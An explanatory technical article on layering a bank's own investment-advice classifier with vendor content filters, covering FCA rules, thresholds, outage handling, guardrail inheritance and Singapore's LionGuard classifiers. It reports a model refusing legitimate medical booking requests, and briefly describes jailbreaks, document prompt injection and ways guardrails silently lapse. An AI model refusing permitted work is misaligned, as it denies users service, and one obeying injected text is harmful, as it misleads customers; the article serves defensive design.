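# Running a custom classifier alongside a vendor's prompt filter in applications built on language models

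## Two filters around one language model

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns it learned from very large amounts of text. Most companies that build customer assistants, search tools or writing aids on these models rent one from a vendor such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Mistral instead of training their own. The vendor usually also supplies a filter that checks the text going into and out of the model for hate, violence and similar harms. Many applications also have their own rules, which their developers enforce with a second filter.

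A vendor filter is the set of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that a model provider or cloud platform runs on prompts and answers. The vendor defines the categories, and developers can adjust them only within set limits. Microsoft, for instance, lets developers choose how severe content must be before its filter flags it, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch the harm categories off. A custom classifier is a model that the developer builds or configures to judge whether text breaks one of the application's own rules, based on the text's meaning rather than on keywords. The two differ in who wrote the rule, so a classifier that applies a developer's own rule is still custom when it runs on a vendor's servers, as it can at AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

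### A rule the vendor never wrote

A British bank might have an assistant that reports balances, books appointments and answers general questions, but must not give personalised investment advice. AWS's *Create Agent with Guardrails* contains sample code for nearly the same assistant. "Guardrail" is the industry's usual word for either kind of filter.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has a precise version of the rule that uses the term "personal recommendation". *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, a section of the FCA's handbook, sets four conditions. The firm makes the recommendation to someone in their capacity as an investor or an investor's agent. The recommendation concerns buying, selling, holding or otherwise dealing in a particular investment. The firm presents it as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances. Finally,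 the firm does not issue it exclusively to the public.

The usual harm categories don't cover this. Microsoft grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, plus attacks on the model itself. A polite suggestion that a customer buy the bank's global fund fits none of these categories. Mistral is a partial exception, since version 2411 of its moderation model has a category for financial advice that is either detailed or tailored. That is broader than the bank's rule, which covers tailored advice but lets the bank explain at length how bonds work to anyone who asks. Mistral's tutorial uses a request for advice on a startup investment as its example of safe text, because it checks only the categories for hate, violence and the like. Only the developer can decide whether investment advice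 is a violation in a given application.

The bank also cannot leave the matter to its supplier. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Other firms have similar local rules. One firm described in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser.

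### From message to reply

Suppose a customer types: "I have some savings in cash. Should I move them into your global fund?"

The message first goes through the input checks, the filters that examine text before the main model reads it. If the bank runs its custom classifier in the application's own code, the classifier checks the message first, and the vendor filter checks it when the application sends it to the hosted model. Either one can block the message. When Microsoft's filter blocks it, the service returns an error that names the category, and the application has to turn that error into something a customer can read.

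If the message passes, the main model receives it along with the system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions on what the model's job is and what to avoid. The model may call a tool, such as a function that fetches an account balance, and read the result before writing an answer. In this arrangement, the vendor filter checks the answer first, as it leaves the hosted model, and then the custom classifier checks it. The customer sees the answer unless one of them flags it, in which case the application shows a substitute, often a stock apology.

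*SoK*, a survey of defences for language models (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives practical reasons for checking both the input and the output. An input check avoids running the model on a message that the application will refuse anyway. An output check catches what the input check missed, but it has to wait for the model's answer.

The bank has a further and more important reason, which is that any breach is in the answer, not the question. AWS describes a banking application that blocks both queries seeking illegal investment advice and responses providing it, but a customer breaks no rule by asking. Under the FCA's *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions*, a firm may, if a customer asks, give its views on the general merits and drawbacks of a course of action, provided it does not express or imply that this is the right course for that customer.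 The customer with savings in cash can therefore get a proper reply. An innocent question can also lead to an improper reply. For example, someone who asks only which funds the bank offers may receive a list with one fund marked as the best for her. An input check that stopped every question about investments would turn away people whom the FCA is encouraging banks to help.

### Scores instead of word lists

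The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. AWS offers one that works by exact match, and the bank could fill it with "invest", "recommend" and "suitable". The filter would then block a customer who asks the assistant to recommend a branch near the station. It would also miss one of the FCA's examples of an implicit recommendation, in which a firm shows several investments and highlights one with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product", because the phrase contains none of the three words. Microsoft's documentation illustrates the opposite error with "You are the bomb!", which it rates as safe under the violence category but which a list containing "bomb" would block.

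A semantic classifier reads the whole text and produces a score, often between 0 and 1, for how well the text fits a category. "Semantic" means only that the score depends on what the words mean together, so far as the classifier has learned to capture this from labelled examples or a written description. Text that scores above a set threshold counts as a violation. With a threshold of 0.7, the bank's advice check would stop a reply scoring 0.8 and pass one scoring 0.6. Mistral returns a score for every category, along with a yes-or-no verdict based on a threshold chosen using its internal tests. Developers can set their own threshold instead, but Mistral warns that policies based on the raw scores may need recalibration when it improves the underlying model.

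A score of 0.6 can mean different things in different filters. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, distinguishes confidence (the classifier's estimated probability that the text is a violation) from severity (how bad the violation would be). Confidence scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, so that about half of the texts scoring 0.5, for example, are violations. GovTech notes that most models are not calibrated by default. It also points out that a score allows more than two responses. In its example, the application logs text in the lowest third of the range, warns the user in the middle third and blocks text in the top third.

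Someone still has to define what the score measures. In AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the developer supplies a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. Its example topic, "Investment Advice", covers both inquiries and recommendations about any management of funds for a return, and one sample phrase is the question of whether stocks are a better investment than bonds. This is much too broad by the FCA's standard. The question mentions no particular investment and calls for general merits and drawbacks, so a British bank that copied the example would refuse conversations it may have. Narrowing the definition is awkward because AWS tells developers to leave out exceptions, and the FCA's four conditions are hard to fit into 200 characters.

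The meaning of a message also depends on what came before it. If a customer has told the firm about her objectives and later comes back through the same channel, the FCA considers that she could reasonably expect the firm to use that information in its next recommendation. "The global fund is a good choice" may be a general remark in one conversation and a personal recommendation in another, and a disclaimer will not reliably change that. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Hassans, describes how a chatbot can explain what an ISA is (a British tax-free savings account), set out the options and then, when pressed, tell the customer what it would do in her position, all in one conversation. A classifier that sees only the latest message will misjudge some of these cases however good it is. Wang and colleagues distinguish filters that work on single words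 or word fragments, on one whole prompt or response, and on an entire session. The bank's rule needs a filter that works on the entire session.

The rule can also change. Hassans explain that since April 2026 the FCA has allowed firms to offer "targeted support", which means suggesting ready-made options to groups of consumers in similar circumstances. A bank that offers this will have to redefine its classifier's category, because the service will include some replies that the classifier used to block.

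### Mistakes and attacks

A wrongful block is a legitimate message or answer that a filter stops, as when a customer asks what a bond is and gets a refusal. A miss is a violating message or answer that a filter lets through, as when the assistant tells a customer that people like her usually choose the growth fund. If the bank lowers the filter's threshold, it lets fewer recommendations through but blocks more harmless explanations of bonds. GovTech suggests leaning towards catching everything in healthcare and towards fewer wrongful blocks in customer service. The bank's assistant provides customer service but is also subject to regulatory scrutiny, so that advice does not settle where its threshold should go.

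Misses can happen without an attacker, since an ordinary customer who keeps asking for a straight answer may eventually get one. Other users deliberately try a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model break its rules, such as a message worded to talk the bank's assistant into recommending a fund despite its instructions. Prompt injection places instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or email. A document that a customer uploads in good faith might contain a line directing the assistant to praise a certain fund, in which case the customer is the victim. Vendor filters commonly look for both jailbreaks and injections. Microsoft lists them separately, as user prompt attacks and indirect attacks, while AWS puts them in one category. For agents (assistants that can act through tools), Microsoft also offers checks on what goes to a tool and what comes back, though these are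 still in preview.

### Coverage and redundancy

Defence in depth is the old security principle of placing several protections around a system so that it is not fully exposed if one fails.

The bank's model has other safeguards besides the two filters. The vendor has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both that training and the filter. The system prompt adds the bank's instructions. Google cautions developers that a model with safety training and a well-designed prompt can still produce harmful output, and so argues for classifiers on inputs and outputs. Limits on tools hold whatever text the model produces. An assistant whose only tools fetch balances and book appointments cannot buy a fund. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) puts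 such limits in its access layer. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA's observations on firms' use of AI in cyber security mention limits on model permissions and human approval for higher-risk actions. Tool limits do little about bad advice, though, because the model needs no tool to give it and the harm can begin when the customer reads it.

People use "defence in depth" for two different arrangements. One is coverage, where each filter handles risks the other wasn't built for. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues describe a stack of this kind, with each layer dealing with a distinct class of risk. They work for the security company Neural Trust, so they have a commercial interest in layered defences. The other arrangement is redundancy, where both filters look for the same thing and one may catch what the other misses. GovTech compares this to slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes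 in one slice sit over solid parts of the next.

The bank has some coverage and some redundancy. Its vendor filter checks for violence and self-harm while its custom classifier checks for investment advice, so the two cover different content and neither backs the other up. If the classifier misses a recommendation, the vendor filter will pass it too, because investment advice isn't among its categories. If the bank adds its own jailbreak check to the vendor's, those two checks are redundant, since one can catch an attempt the other misses. The advice rule can have some redundancy as well, but it has to come from the bank's own checks on the question and on the answer.

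Ignoring the distinction leads to overstated claims. GovTech argues that if a filter detects sexual or otherwise unsuitable language with 95% accuracy, the entire system is at least 95% safe. At best this holds for that one category, and the bank can't use it to judge how the system handles investment advice. Even within the category the claim is doubtful, because accuracy also counts the harmless messages that the filter correctly let through, so 95% accuracy doesn't mean that the filter catches 95% of violations.

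For redundancy to help, the two filters should miss different things. If they miss the same violations more often than chance would produce (correlated misses), the second filter adds less than its separate test results suggest, and simple arithmetic can show how much less. GovTech advises tuning each stacked filter to make few wrongful blocks and relying on the filters together to catch more of the violations. That is reasonable for the bank's two jailbreak checks if their misses differ. It could do real damage if applied to the bank's advice classifier, because a lenient setting there lets recommendations through to a vendor filter that has no category for them.

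## Microsoft Foundry: the vendor filter and what happens when it fails

Microsoft Foundry is the platform Microsoft uses to rent language models to customers and run their agents. If the bank built its assistant there, Foundry would supply the vendor filter. Microsoft calls this filter a guardrail and builds it from controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which Foundry scans for it, and whether Foundry blocks what it finds or only reports it. Microsoft's documentation is unusually explicit that the user still gets an answer when the filter doesn't run.

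### Categories and severity levels

Foundry's classifiers grade text in each of the four harm categories as safe, low, medium or high. These grades measure severity, not confidence. Microsoft sets the default threshold at Medium in all four categories for both prompts and answers, so Foundry blocks text graded medium or high and passes text graded low. To switch a category off, developers must apply for approval through a form.

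The separate detectors for attacks on the model return yes or no instead of a grade. The jailbreak detector is on by default for text models, but the detector for prompt injections in documents is not, so the bank would have to add it before letting customers upload files.

### Which way the threshold runs

Microsoft's current overview is inconsistent about these thresholds. In its table, the Low setting flags content at low severity and above but is labelled "least restrictive", while the High setting flags only the most severe content but is labelled "most restrictive". If the table describes the behaviour correctly, the labels are backwards, because Low flags everything that High flags and more. The troubleshooting advice on the same page repeats the inconsistency by listing "High blocking" as a reason why the filter stops legitimate content.

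Microsoft's other pages mostly support the described behaviour over the labels. A comment in Microsoft's sample code says the filter blocks medium and high content and lets low content through, as expected at the default setting. For a separate set of Windows tools, Microsoft describes "low" as the setting that further reduces the risk of harmful output. A developer's post also supports this reading. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reports choosing "Lowest blocking" and adds in brackets that this means high severity only. But the configuration guide advises developers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and then adjust downward, which, taken literally, means starting with the most permissive setting and tightening it.

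The bank can settle this by sending a sentence that Foundry grades as low for violence, first under the Low setting and then under High. If the behaviour is as described, Foundry will block the sentence under Low and pass it under High. It should also block a sentence graded medium under the default setting. The bank should run these tests on a copy of the assistant that no customer uses, since a newly assigned guardrail takes effect at once.

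Getting this setting wrong could hurt people. If the bank set self-harm to Low, thinking that was the lenient choice, the filter would block messages like Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm text, in which someone who has lost a friend mentions thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A customer who wrote something similar would get an error from the bank's assistant when she should reach a person.

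### What the application receives

Web services report the outcome of a request with a status code, where 200 means success and 400 means the service rejected the request. An application can't rely on this code alone, because several quite different outcomes return 200, as Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* shows.

| What happened | Status | Where the signal is | What the application should do |
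|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the message | 400 | Error code `content_filter` | Explain that there is no answer |
| The filter blocked the answer | 200 | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | Discard any text and show a substitute |
| The filter flagged text without blocking it | 200 | A severity grade or `detected: true`, with `filtered: false` | Record it and continue |
| The filter did not run | 200 | An error inside `content_filter_results` | Apply the bank's rule for outages |
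| The filter ran and passed everything | 200 | `finish_reason` is `stop` or `length`, with no filter error | Continue to the custom classifier |

When a message is blocked, the application should read the error code and ignore the accompanying text. Microsoft's sample error for a blocked prompt carries the message "The response was filtered", which would mislead a developer about what was blocked. Foundry also returns an error about an invalid policy if a request names a guardrail that doesn't exist, for example because of a typo.

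A blocked answer is easier to overlook because Foundry reports the call as successful. The answer usually contains no text, so an application that doesn't check for a block would show the customer an empty reply. With longer answers, Foundry occasionally returns the part that came before the block. The bank should discard that part, because half an explanation of bonds might cover the interest and stop before the risk of losing money. An application that requests several candidate answers in one call has to check each of them, because Foundry can block one and pass the others.

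Reports without blocking, which Microsoft calls annotations, let a developer run a filter in shadow mode, where the filter classifies live traffic and the application records the results without acting on them. Annotations also cover severity levels below the threshold. With violence set to Medium, the bank could count how many ordinary messages Foundry grades as low, and so learn how many a stricter setting would block before adopting it. This works for models, but for agents the overview lists only the action that both annotates and blocks.

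A refusal written by the model itself produces none of these signals. Mujtaba's application kept receiving "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" for medical appointment bookings, despite the permissive filter settings. The model itself was probably declining, since a filter block would normally appear as an error or a `content_filter` finish. Loosening the filter thresholds can't fix such refusals, and an application that counts only filter signals will miss them.

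### When the filter does not run

If the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. Microsoft returns status 200, the model's text and a normal `finish_reason`. The only sign of the failure is an error object inside `content_filter_results`, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that doesn't check for this error will show unfiltered answers for as long as the outage lasts, without anyone at the bank knowing.

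Letting text through when a filter is down or too slow is called failing open. Stopping the text instead is failing closed. Foundry fails open, but it leaves the application enough information to fail closed if the developer prefers. In outline, the code looks like this:

```
reply = ask_model(message)

if reply.status == 400 and reply.error.code == "content_filter":
    return BLOCKED_QUESTION_NOTICE
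if reply.status != 200:
    return TECHNICAL_FAULT_NOTICE

answer = reply.choices[0]
if answer.finish_reason == "content_filter":
    return BLOCKED_ANSWER_NOTICE          # discard any partial text

# ran() is false if the results are missing or contain an error
input_checked  = ran(reply.prompt_filter_results[0].content_filter_results)
output_checked = ran(answer.content_filter_results)

if not input_checked:
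    log("vendor input filter did not run")
    if INPUT_RULE == "fail closed":
        return TRY_LATER_NOTICE
if not output_checked:
    log("vendor output filter did not run")
    if OUTPUT_RULE == "fail closed":
        return TRY_LATER_NOTICE

return custom_output_check(answer.text)
```

Two of these choices go beyond Microsoft's example. Microsoft documents an error in the filter results for the answer, and as a precaution the code also checks for one in the results for the prompt. The code also treats missing results as a failure. Some of Microsoft's sample responses have no filter results even though everything passed, but Microsoft says the general release of February 2024 always returns them, so there is reason to be suspicious if they are missing on that version.

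However this code is rewritten, the model will have processed the message and written its answer by the time the application reads the error, so "fail closed" can only mean withholding the answer. That is good enough for an assistant that explains bonds, but a model that could move money might have moved some before the application found out that nothing had checked the instruction. A bank that wants to stop an unchecked message before the model reads it has to call a filter separately and wait for the verdict.

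Developers can rehearse an outage of Microsoft's filter by feeding the application a saved response that contains the error object, since they can't switch the filter off. This test is worth running because code that handles rare failures otherwise first runs during a real one.

### Choosing what to do in an outage

Many companies route model traffic through a gateway, a program between the application and the model that can call filters itself. AISIX, a gateway from API7, lets developers choose separately for inputs and outputs whether text passes through when a filter fails. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, the `fail_open` setting controls this for input checks by any filter that relies on an outside service, and `output_fail_open` controls it for output checks. By default, both checks now fail closed, blocking the text.

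Other products divide this choice differently or use a single setting. The integration company MuleSoft has a connector for Amazon's guardrails that waits five seconds by default and then rejects the request, unless the developer turns on a "Fail Open" switch. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, a page on connecting one outside filter to the LiteLLM gateway, also describes a single setting, closed by default. Cisco's *Fail modes*, which documents an agent security tool called DefenseClaw, describes one setting for when the checking service returns something unusable and another for when the tool can't reach the service. Both default to open. So a developer who swaps one product for another may reverse the bank's outage behaviour without changing a setting.

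An upgrade can do the same. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX failed open on input. Deployments that relied on that default began rejecting messages during outages once they upgraded. API7's Chinese-language guide *Azure AI Content Safety 安全护栏* still documents the older behavior, in which AISIX passed unchecked messages to the model but withheld unchecked answers from the user. The bank should set its choice explicitly in the configuration, whatever the default is.

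The older arrangement suits an assistant that only generates text. If a broken input check lets a hateful message through, the output check can still block a harmful answer, and the failure may waste only one model call. When the output check is broken, a harmful answer goes straight to the customer. But this reasoning fails for prompt injection, because Microsoft's output check will not catch the answer if a hidden instruction makes the assistant praise a certain fund. The bank should therefore refuse to process uploaded documents when the document detector is down, even if it still accepts typed questions.

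For output, whether to fail open or closed depends on how often the filter is needed. Consider an outage during which the bank's assistant would give 2,000 answers. If the vendor filter normally catches one truly harmful answer in 5,000, failing open would release 0.4 harmful answers on average, while failing closed would block all 2,000 answers. If the bank's own advice classifier normally catches one improper recommendation in 100, failing open would release about 20. With these invented figures, the bank could defend failing open on the vendor's output check and closed on its own. The developer of a homework assistant for children might reasonably fail closed on the vendor's checks for violence and self-harm. These averages assume that traffic during an outage resembles ordinary traffic, which may not be true.

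When the bank's application fails closed, it can still fetch a balance and print it in a fixed sentence without using a model, and it can give out a phone number. It could also use a backup filter, provided that filter doesn't share the fault. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes how LiteLLM can call Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's standalone checking service, before and after the model runs. But Microsoft notes that Foundry's guardrails use classification models from that same service, so a backup that depends on it could fail at the same time as Foundry's filter.

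Whatever the bank chooses, its records should separate outages from violations. If they don't, an outage under a fail-closed rule will look like a sudden wave of abusive customers. *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, the documentation for a later version of AISIX, describes a separate error label for this purpose. The gateway also records the reason whenever a request goes through unchecked.

### Documents and tool calls

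Even when the filter is running, Microsoft applies the four harm categories and the jailbreak detector to the latest user message in an ordinary chat request, rather than to the whole conversation. The bank's custom classifier therefore has to keep track of the conversation itself. AISIX's input checks cover the whole conversation by default, but according to its documentation, one old message that matches a rule can then block every later request in that session. AISIX therefore also offers a setting that checks only the current turn.

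Foundry can scan a retrieved document, such as a web page or an email, for injected instructions only if the developer marks where the document begins and ends within the prompt and formats its contents so that the safety system can parse them. If the bank pastes a customer's letter into the prompt without these steps, the document detector can't identify it. Microsoft also offers "spotlighting", currently in preview, which re-encodes a document so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's words. Spotlighting makes documents longer, which adds to the cost, and it isn't available for agents.

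In an agent, problematic text can appear in tool calls and tool responses as well as in the user's message and the final output. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool, including any data it sends, and a tool response is what the tool returns. Foundry's preview checks cover both, while AWS's guardrails on model calls cover neither, according to a post on AWS's security blog.

Microsoft explains that if Foundry detects a violation in a tool call, the tool doesn't run and the agent stops until the user writes again. If it detects an injection in a tool response, the agent stops immediately and doesn't save the malicious text. A customer who asked for her balance would see the conversation stop for a reason that has nothing to do with her, so the application needs a message to show her.

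These checks also work only with tools that support them. Microsoft lists eight, including Azure AI Search, Azure Functions, SharePoint and Bing. With any other tool, the control stays in the configuration but has no effect. The bank might keep its product leaflets in Azure AI Search and its branch information in a tool outside the list. Although a single setting appears to cover both, Foundry would scan the leaflets for injected instructions but not the branch information.

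### An agent's guardrail replaces its model's

A developer can assign one guardrail to a model and another to an agent built on that model. If both are assigned, Microsoft says the agent's guardrail "fully overrides" the model's.

In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail sets the violence threshold at High for user input and output. The agent's guardrail sets it at Low for both and has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses. Foundry does not use the model's High setting, so it scans the user's message and the final answer at Low and does not scan the tool call or tool response for violence.

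Low flags more than High, so the agent in this example is stricter than its model on input and output, and no protection is lost there. The tool points exist only for agents, so the model's guardrail could never have covered them. If the settings were reversed, with the model at Low and the agent at High, violent text of low or medium severity would pass, although the model's configuration page would still show the strict setting.

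The bank could lose a whole layer this way. Suppose its security team adds the document detector to the model's guardrail. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's, so the detector works at first. Months later, another team gives the agent its own guardrail to adjust the hate threshold. The new guardrail starts from Microsoft's default controls, which don't include the document detector, and nobody thinks to add it. The agent now reads customers' uploads with no check for injected instructions. No error appears, because this is Foundry's documented behavior.

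For a hosted agent, the developer supplies a packaged program and Foundry runs it. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, the agent runs without a content safety guardrail if the developer leaves out the guardrail setting. An ordinary agent would still have its model's guardrail in that case. If the developer of a hosted agent includes the setting but names no policy, Foundry applies the default one.

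Similarly, in AISIX, a guardrail attached to one model doesn't run when a request reaches that model through a group of models, unless the guardrail is also attached to the group.

Microsoft says administrators can require minimum controls for every model deployment in a subscription. But an agent's guardrail replaces its model's, so the bank shouldn't assume that these minimums protect its agents. It can look up in Foundry which policy a hosted agent is using, then send a prompt that the policy should block and check for the 400 error. The test prompt is better evidence than the lookup because it takes the same path as a customer's message. The bank needs one test prompt for every control it depends on, and should repeat the tests whenever anyone edits a guardrail.

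### Harmless text that the filter blocks

Developers on Microsoft's public question board have described wrongful blocks in some detail. These anecdotes suggest that wrongful blocks have more than one cause, but don't show how often they happen, because none includes the total number of requests.

Some look like plain classifier errors. In *Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026), a developer of a quotation system for industrial safety equipment reports that a search for a gas detection tube, used to monitor workplace air, returned a 400 error. The filter had graded one category, related to physical harm, as medium and cleared the rest. The developer suspects that a chemical term in the product's name triggered it. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, 2025) describes a French chatbot instructed to ask new users whether they prefer the formal or the informal word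 for "you". The filter labelled that instruction "Sexual (medium)". Pierre-Yves found such errors much more frequent in French than in English.

Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages, including French, so a lack of language support doesn't explain the error. Microsoft warns that quality may vary in other languages. A British bank with customers who write in Polish or Welsh would have to test the classifiers in those languages itself.

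Other blocks come from the category definitions, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't prevent them. Another developer, replying to Pierre-Yves, complained that the filter flagged half the material in a project to summarise publications about wartime in Sri Lanka. The default threshold blocks medium-severity violence, which Microsoft defines to include historical references to genocide and references to terrorist groups and events, even when the text doesn't endorse them. The filter may therefore have been applying its rule correctly, even though the rule was wrong for this developer's project. Slurs quoted in research papers count only as low-severity hate, which the default threshold allows.

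Microsoft's severity definitions can be hard to apply to medical notes. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, was building a transcription service for psychiatrists and reports that the filter blocked standard phrases, such as a note that a patient had denied suicidal thoughts. Adjusting the filters and requesting an exemption had not helped. The definitions place medical contexts under safe, personal experiences related to self-harm under low, and "personal experiences about self-harm/suicide" under medium. A clinical note could plausibly fit any of the three, and only medium is above the default threshold. A moderator on the board replied that the system can't inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent.

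A custom classifier can't help these users because it can only block more text, not release what Foundry has blocked. The developer has to change the vendor filter's settings instead, by raising the threshold to High, applying to have a category switched off, or using a request header to name a different guardrail for particular requests. A hospital could use that header to give authenticated clinicians a more permissive guardrail than the public gets. The hospital's own server should set the header so that users can't choose their guardrail.

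The bank can't tell from anecdotes whether it has a problem, so it needs a count. It could take 1,000 real customer messages that its staff have judged harmless, send them through the filter and count how many it blocks. Five blocks would put the rate for this traffic at about 0.5%. The bank should also read those five messages, because a misread product name and a category that forbids the bank's own subject matter need different fixes.

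## Singapore's government classifiers: building filters for an application's own rules

A vendor's settings change how much its filter blocks, but not what its categories mean or which languages its classifiers were trained on. GovTech ran into both limits when it put language models into Singapore's public services. It built its own classifiers, released several, and described in detail how it made them.

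### Two gaps in the general filters

The first gap was language. Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, a creole based on English that borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often within one sentence. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of "ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, which forum users have turned into a slur for Indians. A filter trained mainly on Western text is unlikely to score it as hateful.

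The second gap was relevance. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) describe a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code when asked. The request is harmless, and a programming assistant should accept it, so no vendor can offer a fixed "off-topic" category. Amazon and Microsoft let developers define custom topics, but GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails* points out that the developer then has to say what counts as off-topic or supply examples of it. For a healthcare chatbot, that includes almost everything people talk about.

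### LionGuard: a small classifier on top of an embedding

LionGuard, GovTech's filter for harmful content, has two parts. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A much smaller classifier then turns the numbers into a score. For the first version, Foo and Khoo used ridge regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. They also tried a neural network, which did slightly worse.

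The team used the embedding model as it was and trained only the small classifier on Singaporean text. They collected about 8.9 million comments posted between 2020 and 2023 on the HardwareZone forum and on Singaporean sections of Reddit. Few were unsafe, partly because moderators had already removed the worst, so the team took 69,000 comments from threads that covered controversial subjects or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest. Even so, only about 6% of these comments were labelled unsafe, and just 82 were labelled for self-harm.

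Foo and Khoo used language models to label their texts. Three human labels for every text would have cost about S$83,000 at the rate they paid crowd workers for a later check. Their prompt defined seven categories (hate, harassment, public harm, self-harm, sexual content, toxic language and violence), explained common slang, and told the model to consider each category in turn and give a reason. They tried four models on 200 difficult texts that they had labelled themselves, and dropped Llama 2 because it marked nearly everything unsafe. Only 73% of its flags were correct, hardly better than the 71.5% that flagging every text would have achieved. They trained the main classifier, which separates safe from unsafe text, only on the 99,597 texts on which the other three models agreed.

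Three crowd workers labelled each of 11,997 texts, and all three gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 52.9% of them. When the workers were unanimous and the models were too, the two groups agreed 94.1% of the time. But those were the easy texts, so this agreement is weak evidence about the disputed ones. The bank would have the same problem if it asked its compliance staff to label borderline investment answers. It should settle their disagreements in its written definition before it trains a classifier.

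Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. With a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.63, compared with 0.56 and 0.74 for OpenAI's moderation service. LionGuard therefore missed far fewer unsafe texts but wrongly blocked more safe ones. On a summary measure that covers all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect, LionGuard scored 0.819, OpenAI's service 0.675, Google's Perspective 0.588 and Meta's LlamaGuard 0.459.

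This comparison favours LionGuard in one respect, because the same three language models labelled both its training texts and the test texts. LionGuard had therefore been trained to reproduce those models' labels, while its competitors had not.

The choice of embedding model mattered much more than the choice of classifier. When Foo and Khoo replaced their general-purpose embedding model with one trained on Singlish, the score fell from 0.819 to 0.194. They suspect the model's size and training method explain the difference. A developer therefore needs to test several embedding models on the application's own text rather than pick one by its description.

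### The second version and its scores

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) kept the earlier design but changed most of the parts. It switched to an OpenAI embedding, which represents each text as a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier that reads this embedding takes up 3.2 megabytes and has one output for each of six categories, plus one for whether the text is safe or unsafe overall.

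Four of the categories have two levels of severity. For hateful content, level 1 is discriminatory remarks and level 2 is hate speech. The classifier returns two probabilities for such a category:

- p₁, the probability that the text reaches at least level 1
- p₂, the probability that it reaches level 2

Anything at level 2 is also at level 1, so p₂ cannot exceed p₁. A developer can block text when p₂ is high and log it when only p₁ is high.

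The training set shrank to 26,207 texts. Most were local comments, with some public English data and some comments that a language model had rewritten as chatbot questions. Three language models again labeled the texts, after the team had compared six candidate models with six human annotators. The team again left out texts on which the three models disagreed. Local text accounted for nearly all of the classifier's performance. The classifier reached an average F1 (a combination of precision and recall that is high only when both are) of 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English data, and 81.5% when trained on both.

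Artificial training text was less useful when it came from translation. To improve the weak results in Tamil, Tan and colleagues had a language model translate Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil. A classifier trained only on the Singlish comments scored 50.9 on one Tamil test, and adding the translations lowered the score to 23.1. After reading samples, they suspect that the translations often lost the insult or the context. The final training set contains no machine-translated text.

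They compared LionGuard 2 with commercial filters in 2025, with these F1 scores:

| Test set | LionGuard 2 | OpenAI | AWS | Azure | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech's own test set | 77.0 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 53.8 | 36.8 |
| RabakBench, Singlish | 88.1 | 64.0 | 69.6 | 66.0 | 62.5 |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 66.6 | 7.4 | no support | 48.7 | 73.4 |
| SGHateCheck, Singlish | 98.8 | 89.6 | 82.2 | 76.8 | 81.8 |
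| BeaverTails, general English | 73.7 | 65.4 | 76.4 | 54.6 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation test, general English | 70.5 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 70.6 | 74.8 |

LionGuard 2 also led on RabakBench in Chinese and Malay, scoring 78.4 in one and 87.8 in the other. Two of the paper's tables differ on which score belongs to which language, but both scores are higher than any competitor's in either language. Google's filter did better in Tamil.

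LionGuard 2's lead is larger on its own team's test. In Singlish, it beats the best commercial filter by 18.5 points on RabakBench, which the same team built, and by 9.2 points on SGHateCheck, which shares only one author with LionGuard 2. The team also mapped every vendor's categories onto its own and applied a threshold of 0.5 throughout, which may not suit the vendors' filters. In general English, LionGuard 2 has no consistent advantage, so the table doesn't show that a British bank needs its own hate-speech filter. The bank might well need one if its customers wrote in a language or dialect that the vendor had neglected.

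Retraining LionGuard 2 takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. As an alternative, the team fine-tuned LlamaGuard, a language model with eight billion parameters, which took 16 hours on a specialised graphics processor. The fine-tuned LlamaGuard did about as well as LionGuard 2 on GovTech's test set and scored four points higher on RabakBench's Singlish section.

The small classifier works only with the embedding model it was trained with, so GovTech may have to retrain and retest it if the supplier updates that model. LionGuard 2.1 uses Google's Gemini embeddings, according to GovTech's demonstration page. A developer who follows this design with a hosted embedding model also sends every message to another company, and must decide what the application does when that company's service is down.

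### The off-topic detector

GovTech's second problem was harder to collect data for, because a new chatbot has no users and so no record of off-topic questions. Chua and colleagues solved this by having a language model write examples, known as synthetic data.

The team first described the unwanted behaviour in writing, defining it as any prompt irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. They also listed awkward cases, such as very short messages and messages in several languages.

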